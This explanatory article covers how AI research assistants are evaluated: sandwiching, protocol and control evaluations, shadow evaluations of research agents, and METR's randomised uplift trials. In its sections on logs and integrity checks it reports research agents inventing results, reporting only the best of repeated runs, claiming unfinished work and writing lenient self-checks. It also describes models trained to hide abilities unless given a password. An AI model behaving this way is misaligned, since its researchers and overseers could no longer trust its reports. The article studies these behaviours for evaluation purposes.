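# Measuring an AI research assistant: direct use compared with sandwiching

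## What is being measured, and two ways to measure it

An AI research assistant is a language model, or a software agent built on one, that people use for parts of research such as finding and summarising papers, proposing hypotheses, writing and running code, and analysing results. Developers and research groups evaluate these assistants in two main ways to decide how far to rely on them. In direct evaluation, people use the assistant for the research they want help with, and the evaluator judges the results. In a sandwiching experiment, the evaluator picks a task on which the model knows more than its supervisors, lets those supervisors use or train the model, and then scores the outcome against stronger experts or known answers.

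Two methods are needed because research questions, unlike exams and programming exercises, don't come with an answer key or automatic tests. Suppose a team at an AI company wants to find out whether a new training method removes dishonest behaviour from a language model or only makes it harder to notice. Nobody knows the answer. The team gives the question to an AI assistant and a day later has twelve pages of experiments, plots and conclusions. The researchers can check that the code runs and that the cited papers exist, but the only sure way to check the conclusion is to do the research again by other means, which is the work they wanted to avoid by using an assistant.

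### Three quantities in one question

When the team asks whether the model will help, it conflates three quantities, and a model can score well on one and badly on another.

The most familiar thing to measure is capability, meaning what the model can do when a skilled person prompts it, gives it tools or trains it further. Evaluators call the effort to bring out this level of performance *elicitation*. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sorts the common methods into two categories. Evaluators can write prompts and supporting software for a "helpful-only" model (a version without the usual training to refuse requests), or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the specific ability being tested.

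METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for measuring an enhanced model rather than the model as it comes. Someone may later modify the model, for instance after a theft or an open release. Even if nobody can modify it, it is hard to predict the most that clever prompting will achieve once many users try. And outside evaluators may suspect that someone has adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test. These are good reasons for anyone worried about danger, who needs to know the most a model could do. The team in the example has less use for knowing that maximum, since it may never find the prompt that reaches it.

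How much a given team gets out of the model is a separate quantity, usually lower than what the model can do. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, starts from this gap. Her example was GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. It had absorbed so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but a user who simply asked for advice tended to get an imitation of a random stranger on the internet. Cotra added that a user who knows less than the model has no obvious way to tell whether an answer is the best the model can do.

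Supervision, which the field often calls *oversight*, is whether the people using the model catch its errors. An invented example shows why it needs its own measurement. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 research questions correctly when an expert prompts it. Two less expert teams each get 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Team A reads sceptically and accepts 50 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so 17% of the 60 findings it relies on are false. Team B accepts 55 of the correct answers and 35 of the wrong ones, so 39% of the 90 findings it relies on are false. The model's capability and the quality of the answers it gave are the same for both teams, so the difference comes only from supervision.

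Neither team can detect any of this itself. Team B appears 50% more productive than Team A to itself and its managers, with 90 findings against 60. A wrong answer that a team has accepted looks the same as a right one, and only someone who already has the correct answers can tell them apart.

### Direct evaluation

Direct evaluation measures what a team gets out of the assistant on the questions the team cares about, under its normal working conditions. The results don't have to generalize from a test to the real task, because the evaluation uses the real task. But there is no answer key, so evaluators have to rely on what people can observe: whether researchers finish sooner, whether specialists who read the output find it sound, and whether later work supports it.

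The last of these has some promise. In her essay, Cotra notes that recognising a good outcome, especially in hindsight, is usually easier for people than producing one. Her example is a model that predicts share prices. Developers could train one copy on financial analysts' feedback and another on how the shares performed over the following year, then compare the two. In research, replications and follow-up studies provide hindsight, but they are slow, and many findings never get any. Cotra was also wary of relying on outcomes because she expected that sufficiently capable systems could one day interfere with the cameras and sensors people use to measure those outcomes.

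### Sandwiching, as Cotra proposed it

Cotra wanted a way to practise, on the models of 2021, for a time when models exceed every human supervisor, rather than a way to grade research assistants. She was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, summarising or writing stories, where no simple formula can measure how well the model did. She contrasted these with the game of Go, where the result of each game is an exact training signal. Training on that signal is enough to bring out the full strength of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, although it plays moves that top professionals might not recognise as good. For a fuzzy task, the natural training signal is human opinion, which becomes inadequate once the model knows more than the human.

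The closest existing work Cotra could find was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020). It trained a language model on people's ratings of its summaries of Reddit posts, and the model's summaries surpassed those written by the people who had posted them. By Cotra's account, though, the model had not really gone beyond what the paid raters could evaluate, since they could still compare two summaries and tell which was better.

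Her next step was to place the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the chosen task and one more capable, and then to look for a method by which the less capable group could reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. She gave three examples:

- Expert software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles. People who cannot program then try to match that performance by some other process.
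- Specialists in economics or physics train a model to answer long questions in their field, and people who know very little about the field try to do as well.
- People fluent in English and French train a translation model. The challengers are fluent in one of the languages and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary.

Cotra expected the weaker group to need several kinds of help. Other models could explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers. The organisers could break a problem into pieces and spread them over many people, or get the model to justify its answers in terms a layperson can follow. They would also have to train the workers and learn to separate the workers' sound judgements from noise. The organisers must keep the experts' own knowledge out of all this help. If it ends up in the tools that the weaker group uses, the experiment no longer shows what people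 could do in a field where no such experts exist.

The expert-trained model gives an estimate of capability, and the weaker group's result shows what people can obtain when they cannot check the work themselves. Since both results come from the same underlying model, much of the difference between them is due to supervision. This comparison isolates the effect of supervision better than real use can, but it is artificial. Cotra acknowledged that her approach, by design, makes the work much harder than it has to be for somebody who only wants a useful model. A company building a coding assistant, for example, would ask its programmers.

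She also tentatively addressed what happens once a model surpasses the best experts, who form the upper layer of the sandwich. If the same aids have worked in several fields and for people at several levels of skill, she saw no reason why they should stop working when the model moves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Every use of sandwiching to predict performance on open research needs some version of this assumption. It means extrapolating from a non-programmer supervising code to an expert supervising work beyond all experts, and the experiment cannot test that last step.

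### From supervisors to whole protocols

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, used the word "protocol" more broadly in a 2024 post, *Protocol evaluations*. He meant the whole set of techniques a developer uses to train, check and deploy a model, and the developer's question is whether they work as a whole. In one of his examples, the developer takes a model through initial training and training on human feedback, tests it with honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), and searches for deliberately planted flaws in the model's code. Finally, people read the outputs that GPT-4 has marked as most suspicious.

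To find out, the developer chooses a field in which somebody has the correct answers, runs the exact protocol there, and keeps these "held-out answers" from the model and everyone supervising it until scoring. Roger notes that people sometimes call this approach sandwiching. He uses the term broadly to cover tests of any part of a protocol, not only human oversight.

Cotra's arrangement is then one way of obtaining held-out answers. If the evaluator limits the quality of the labour in the protocol, ordinary experts will know more than the participants and can mark the results. *Measuring progress in scalable oversight*, an early test of a basic version of Cotra's idea, used non-expert humans, and the work on "weak-to-strong generalization" used a small model. Another way is to leave the labour at its real strength and change the subject, for example by using string theory to test a protocol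 intended for AI alignment research.

Roger made the change because he saw a problem with deliberately weakened supervisors. The evaluator observes how well weak labour does by the standard of human experts, but wants to know how well expert labour will do by the standard of what is actually good. The first may be a poor guide to the second, and nobody can say exactly how weak the supervisors should be. A protocol that would serve real researchers well may fail with supervisors who know almost nothing, while supervisors who know nearly as much as the experts barely test it.

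Sandwiching is a kind of protocol evaluation. Readers sometimes take the two for rivals, perhaps because the full title of Roger's post contrasts "good analogies" with "control", but both of those are protocol evaluations, and sandwiching is an example of the first. The developer runs the model as it is, in a setting close to the real one, and compares the results with held-out answers. In a control evaluation, a separate team substitutes a model that is trying to do harm, and the developer checks whether the protocol still works. Roger recommends using both kinds, because a model secretly working against its developers could behave well throughout a sandwiching experiment.

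He also distinguishes sandwiching from the standard machine learning practice of setting aside a random part of the data for testing. In that practice, the test cases come from the same source as the cases the system will be used on, so the result applies to them without an analogy. A team with an open research question cannot do this because it has no solved cases from that question to set aside.

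### The disagreement of 2024

In a short exchange in the comments under Roger's post, one reader took the post to be about measuring what models can do, and asked in effect why anyone would use sandwiching if more direct measurements were available. The reader's own answer was that sandwiching measures faster how capabilities generalise, that is, how well ability on some tasks carries over to others, because the evaluator can collect the test set ahead of time or have a special-purpose AI do the supervising. For the best evaluation of a research assistant, however, the reader thought it was more reliable to use it as a research assistant.

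The same reader doubted that a model's success in string theory would be much evidence that it could help with alignment research. The reader thought alignment help depends far more than string theory help on the model having learned to give good suggestions, not just ones that people rate highly.

According to the reply, the evaluations in the post were meant to test whether oversight and the other parts of a protocol are enough to avoid alignment failures, not to measure capabilities. The reply added that "measuring capabilities should be easy." The first commenter conceded the point and said they had misread the post.

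The concession was only about what the post said. The reader's claim about speed and reliability may still be true of research assistants, whatever Roger had in mind. The confusion is also easy to fall into, because an evaluator can use the same held-out answers to score the model working alone, which measures capability, and to score the model together with its supervisors, which measures something else.

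The exchange left two claims open. The first, that sandwiching is quicker and direct use more reliable, combines several questions that evidence could settle separately. One is whether a test set collected in advance, which saves waiting for real research to finish, predicts performance on questions nobody had thought of when the evaluator assembled it. Another is whether an AI supervisor, which saves recruiting people, overlooks the same errors that people do. The reliability of direct use depends on whether those who judge the output can tell correct research from research that is merely convincing, which Team B could not do.

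The second claim, that capability is easy to measure, is somewhat plausible when a cooperative model takes a test with an answer key. But *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on how well elicitation techniques work, notes numerous cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. For its experiments, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability, but steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) did not. An evaluator who had tried only steering would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability. Capability is even harder to measure in open research, where the evaluator must both draw out the ability and recognise a correct result without an answer key.

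## Giving the assistant real research questions

Two studies tested AI agents on open research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent follows the original study without seeing it. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected follow-up projects that nobody had yet carried out and gave them to nine agents. The agents in both studies worked almost entirely alone, so the results are about handing over a whole project, which is only one way a research team might use an assistant.

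### Choosing the question

Some evaluators let the agent pick its own question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five papers produced this way high on correctness and low on novelty. Letting the agent choose tests more of the research process, but when a paper is weak, it is hard to tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault. For this reason, Lee and colleagues had scientists supply the direction.

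For the shadow evaluations, two research teams each wrote out the central question of a paper they had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and tried not to hint at promising approaches. The evaluators could then judge the agent's paper by whether it would be accepted there. One team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked whether researchers can describe and control a language model's "personas" (its stable patterns of behaviour) as positions in a space of traits, by changing the model's internal parameters. The other team, from the University of Toronto, asked the agent to design a detector for TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate because new data differ from its examples.

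Lee and colleagues gathered 15 projects from 10 scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and every project needs only computation, so an agent can complete it in code. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. An AI agent expanded the replies into detailed task descriptions and grading questions. The scientists then made 112 edits to these. About half the projects have no single number to improve. In one, the agent must decide which experiment would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and then find out that amount.

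### Ruling out contamination

Contamination would spoil either test, because an agent that has read the answer no longer has to do the research. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents access to the open web and relied on neither paper being public. Lee and colleagues also allowed web access, after the scientists confirmed that they knew of no published work on the proposed follow-ups.

Published papers are far easier to obtain. According to Kirgis and colleagues, *Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used them to test specialised agent systems in the natural sciences. The systems wrote full papers, and experts other than the original authors compared these with published studies. An evaluator can do this at any time without the authors' cooperation, but can't be sure that the agent hasn't already seen the findings.

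The papers used in a shadow evaluation also don't stay secret. The personas paper came out after the shadow evaluation ended, so a later model may find it online or learn it in training. Lee and colleagues have put their tasks and the agents' papers on the web, which creates a similar risk for anyone who reuses the 15 projects. To repeat a shadow evaluation without this risk, an evaluator needs new unpublished papers and willing authors every time.

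### Setting time, money and computing power

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see the most agents could do, so they tried to make the budget generous. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, and a virtual computer, $3,000 of credit for running the language model, and further credit for GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI models). The papers' authors helped set amounts they thought would allow a substantial answer.

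The agents in the two main runs spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 credit, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, so a shortage of money can't be the main reason these runs failed. The full $3,000 is still modest by the standards of a leading laboratory. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI put its researchers' median daily spending on coding agents at $2,400 in October 2026.

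Lee and colleagues set no time limit. On the scientists' advice, they gave six of the projects a server with eight high-end GPUs and ran the other nine on ordinary processors. Agents often stopped before completing a submission, so the researchers restarted them up to five times, each time telling the agent to check the state of its work. The 135 runs averaged about 14 hours each. An agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones.

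### Letting the agent work

To run for days, a language model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it is called again. Lee and colleagues ran nearly every model in its developer's scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues chose OpenClaw, which works with models from different developers, and ran Claude Opus 4.8 in it because that model had done best in trial runs. They changed the scaffold only in ways that would help with machine learning research in general. If they had adapted it to the two questions, they would partly have been testing their own ideas about how to answer them.

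OpenClaw, the general scaffold the team chose, had a fault that crashed sessions with Anthropic's models. The team's repair reset the agent 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. Each reset erased some of what the agent had built up in its working memory.

Human help can make an agent look more capable than it is, so the team recorded every intervention. The three interventions were the repair, the 24-hour extension, and a request to rewrite drafts that people could not follow. The agents could also get criticism from AI reviewers, including a copy of the model given only the finished paper and a conference review form.

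### Grading the result

Each paper's lead author reviewed the agent's work on a NeurIPS-style form. David Africa gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". Africa rated his confidence at 4 out of 5, and Nguyen rated his at 5.

The reviews show what an expert grader can add to a score. The personas agent had studied five apparently hand-picked traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. Africa pointed out that this is close to circular, because if you train a model on text typical of a trait and then count words typical of that trait, the control you find may be partly an artefact.

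The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a detector that ignores the model's internals, which Nguyen thought was essentially a copy of earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on data with real changes.

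Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of GPU hours of experiments. They also found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Africa found one result significant: training a model on the *style* of a misaligned model did not make it misbehave more broadly. Before the runs, the median forecast among 12 of the study's coauthors was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve, but this did not happen.

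### Reading the logs

A finished paper may not show how the agent got its results. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues examined two well-known research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. They found that both had invented results when experiments went badly, and had run an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. Shah said uncovering this took "a lot of sleuthing", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*.

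Reading the logs is slow. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on theirs, according to their companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Evaluators increasingly use other AI agents to search the logs, but *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, warns that these agents make mistakes and need evaluation themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which their agents failed:

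- They misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets, and then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
- They responded to criticism without much creativity. When their own AI reviewer rejected draft after draft, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
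- They did not go back and start again. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a new one, with more than 100 hours left.
- They had little sense of their resources. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- They lost track of instructions. Both final papers ran over the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review it had been told to get.

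The logs are better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become locked into an early belief. The study's design may also have contributed to this behaviour, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question.

To find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Many of the same failures appeared. The agent ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and handed in badly formatted figures. It also managed its money badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours idle. It did better at finding data, using a dataset with real changes where the Opus agent had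 relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

### Fifteen follow-up projects, nine agents

Lee and colleagues replaced the question "is this a good paper?" with a checklist fixed before any agent started. Its items fall under three conditions. *Integrity* means that the paper matches its code and logs and claims nothing that the agent did not do. *Completeness* means that the agent handed in all the required files and records. *Sufficiency* means that the work meets the bar set by the scientist. For each condition k,

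p_k = items passed ÷ all items under that condition.

Under strict grading, a submission counts as valid only if p_k = 1 on all three. A looser grading requires p_k ≥ 0.9. An AI grader, GPT-6 Astra, marked every submission four times, and an item passed if at least three verdicts were favourable. When the original scientists checked the grading, GPT-6 Astra agreed with them fully on whether papers met the follow-up direction, but less well on scientific quality.

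None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. The models differed widely:

| Model | Integrity items passed | Completeness and sufficiency items passed | Papers passing the whole integrity check, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
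| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the strict rule that a paper must pass every item. A hypothetical paper with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent items would pass all 40 only 13% of the time. The looser grading gives a better idea of how much improvement is still needed. Under it, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met the integrity condition, eight met the completeness condition and four met the scientist's bar.

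Some failures are less serious than others. In 128 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate, for example because the agent had not saved a dated plan before running its tests. That makes a result harder to trust but doesn't make it wrong. Missing the scientific targets is a more direct failure, which occurred in 83 submissions.

GPT-6 Astra did the grading and also received the highest score. The scientists' check cannot show whether it favoured its own work, because they read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead over the other models is therefore less certain than the finding that no model met every condition.

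The integrity results seem to clash with the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a more attractive result, whereas all 15 of that model's papers failed Lee and colleagues' check, nine of them for claiming work that hadn't been finished. Part of the explanation is that Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception in favour of a marketable conclusion, while a paper could fail Lee and colleagues' check over any mismatch with its code, even an innocent one. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the final draft.

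Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then wrote a completion check based on that schedule. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote down the shortfall instead of fixing it, much as the shadow agents had answered criticism with caveats.

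### Blind review and automatic scoring

Evaluators can submit an AI-written paper to a conference under blind review, so that the graders don't know an AI wrote it. The developers of AI Scientist v2 sent three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The AI company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a language technology conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

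Acceptance is a noisy signal, however. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results: about half the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. The last two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and 12 papers are on both lists, the committees disagree on 24 papers, about a quarter of the total, and half the papers each committee accepts are rejected by the other.

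Developers can also take advantage of the noise because they can easily generate more papers. If each of a system's papers had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success to announce. AI Scientist v2's result is easier to interpret because the number of submissions is public. Blind review may also be starting to depend partly on the judgments of other AI systems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that all 22,977 main-track papers in full review at one recent conference received a labelled AI review.

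A blind comparison can also give more favourable results than the shadow evaluations did. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study in which 936 agents published 936 papers. In blind comparisons with human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. Only 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. At least some of the ratings came from language models that read only the text, and the researchers warn that reviews of this kind missed errors in the code. The high marks for clarity also contrast with the reactions of Africa and Nguyen, who struggled to work out what their agents had done.

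Automatic scoring needs no reviewers. In RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems, software measures the result, and evaluators can compare agents with human experts under the same time limit. Such tests are easy to repeat and leave little room for opinion. But they work only where someone can specify success in advance, and the shadow agents failed mostly at things no such test would have measured, such as choosing convincing data or abandoning a bad approach. An evaluator who judged only their engineering would have rated them much higher.

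### Two papers, two reviewers

Two rejections are very little evidence by themselves. If each paper had the 30% chance of acceptance the coauthors forecast, and the two outcomes were independent, both would be rejected 49% of the time. The chance of every paper being rejected would fall below 5% only with nine papers. The case that agents can't yet do this kind of research therefore depends much more on the reviews and logs, where the same mistakes recur, than on the scores.

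The graders were not neutral either. Each had worked on the question for months and knew that an AI had written the paper. Africa wrote, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests that he was judging it partly against his own approach. But his main objections, that the traits were hand-picked and the measure was circular, don't depend on that approach. The agent's own AI reviewer, which had not seen the original paper, raised both.

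One safeguard is to restrict what graders may require. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), an evaluation of agents on physics research, includes a reference study for comparison, but graders may not impose a requirement found only in that study. Shadow evaluators could adopt the same rule or add a second expert who has never seen the original paper. A second reviewer would also help with ordinary disagreement, since personal taste can affect an author's review as much as anyone else's.

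Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. One of them, Stephan Rabanser, also co-wrote the TabPFN paper. They recruited coauthors with other views and released the reviews, but they are withholding the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the still-unpublished project.

Dependence on the scaffold is harder to deal with. A reader of the companion essay argued that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The Codex run makes it unlikely that a defect specific to OpenClaw explains everything, but it changed both the model and the scaffold, so it can't separate their effects. It also covered only one of the two questions.

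The shadow results may also understate what agents can do now, because models have improved. In Lee and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 passed the integrity check on none of its papers, while the newer Opus 5.5 passed it on four. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, but they do not seem to have published a second round by early October 2026. Princeton University says that CRUX, the wider project behind their study, aims to run a new experiment every one to two months, on subjects including AI research and governance.

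### When someone already has an answer

A shadow evaluation uses a real research question, but it is still partly a proxy for using an assistant on an unsolved one. The researchers have already finished their study, so unlike a team starting on an open problem, they know that the question can be answered, roughly how much work it takes, and that the answer is enough for a conference paper.

Some of that knowledge can get into the task even when the authors avoid hints. The TabPFN agent was told why existing detectors fail and which features of the model a good detector should exploit. The personas agent was told to change the model's parameters and not its internal activity. Researchers often spend months working out which version of a problem is worth attacking, and in both cases the authors had already done this.

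Grading is also better than it could be in normal use because the study is already finished. Nguyen could confirm from experience that the signals the TabPFN agent had tried don't work, and could still see that the agent's general conclusion was unsupported. A team that gave an agent the same question without having studied it would have had to find this out for itself. The authors' answer thus serves the same purpose as the held-out answers in a sandwiching experiment, but the question comes from the field the evaluator cares about, so no analogy with another subject is needed. The design has no supervisor who lacks the answer and must decide whether to believe the agent, so a shadow evaluation cannot measure how often a team would accept a wrong result.

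Lee and colleagues' projects are closer to open research because nobody has carried them out. For the same reason, the scientists can list only conditions that a good paper must meet. An agent could meet them all and still write a paper that is dull or rests on a mistake nobody anticipated, so Lee and colleagues leave the judgement of scientific merit to experts.

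## Measuring how much the assistant speeds up researchers

Most researchers use the assistant for only parts of their work, rather than handing over a whole project as in the shadow evaluations. Evaluators therefore also need to measure *uplift*, which is how much more researchers get done with the assistant than without it. Asking people to estimate their own uplift is easy, but they can be badly wrong about their own speed, so some evaluators run randomised trials instead. METR ran the best-known of these with programmers, whose work is easier to time and check than most research.

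### Letting a coin flip decide

In METR's design, each participant lists the tasks they plan to do and estimates how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigns each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The participant does the tasks and records the time, and the evaluator calculates

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

An S of −50% means tasks take half as long when people may use AI, and an S of +100% means they take twice as long. Without the coin flip, people would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and the evaluator couldn't separate the effect of AI from the differences between tasks. Everyone does some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in skill between participants also matter less.

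Participants have to describe their tasks before the coin flip. If the evaluator counted finished tasks or lines of code, AI could raise the count without more work getting done, because people might split a job into smaller pieces or produce longer code that does the same thing. Timing a task described in advance avoids this, as long as the finished work is equally good with and without AI.

### Slower with AI, and unaware of it

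*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the first METR trial. Its 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. They completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Other developers usually reviewed the code before a project accepted it, which helped keep quality steady. Research rarely has such a check, so a scientist who finishes sooner may have accepted more wrong answers.

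Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts developers made before the coin flip.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

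Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more on prompting, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI;
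- they already knew their projects very well;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI's output was unreliable;
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

A researcher writing a short analysis script from scratch is in a very different position from the developers in the study, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also found that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, so an evaluator who counted lines would have reported a gain.

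### The follow-up, and the tasks nobody submitted

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February, with confidence intervals, which are the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data:

| Participants | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
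| 10 of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have saved no time. METR still thinks developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and probably more than the second trial measured, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

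The main problem is that many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks by hand, and these are likely to be the people who expect the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

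An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. They submit 60 tasks on which AI is little help and cuts the time to 9.6 hours. They withhold the other 40, on which AI would cut it to five hours. The trial can measure only the submitted tasks, so it gives a saving of 4%. Over all 100 tasks, however, the developers need

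60 × 9.6 + 40 × 5 = 776 hours

instead of 1,000, a saving of 22.4%. Recruiting more developers who behave in the same way wouldn't help. It would narrow the confidence interval around 4%, and the wrong answer would look more certain. METR thinks that the missing people and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias, but they probably include the heaviest users of AI.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining no-AI times are too short, and AI again appears to save less time than it does.

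Timing tasks has become harder because developers now run several agents at once. If a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something else during the two hours that the agent runs, they could record the task as taking either 20 minutes or two hours and 20 minutes. The shorter figure is closer to the human effort, but a developer who switches between four agents may not know how much time they spent on each.

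METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "now unreliable", but says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of that study's data, argues that AI is now so common in software work that nobody is likely to repeat these measurements, and that researchers should try to learn more from the old data.

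### Giving everyone the same task

If the evaluator chooses the task, participants can't withhold it. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as people type. The researchers paid programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and the estimated speed-up was 56%. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is nothing like this, and that the AI's training data probably included many similar servers. A fixed task gives a clean comparison, but if the evaluator picks one that suits AI, the result will overstate how much AI helps with other work.

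METR returned to fixed tasks in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

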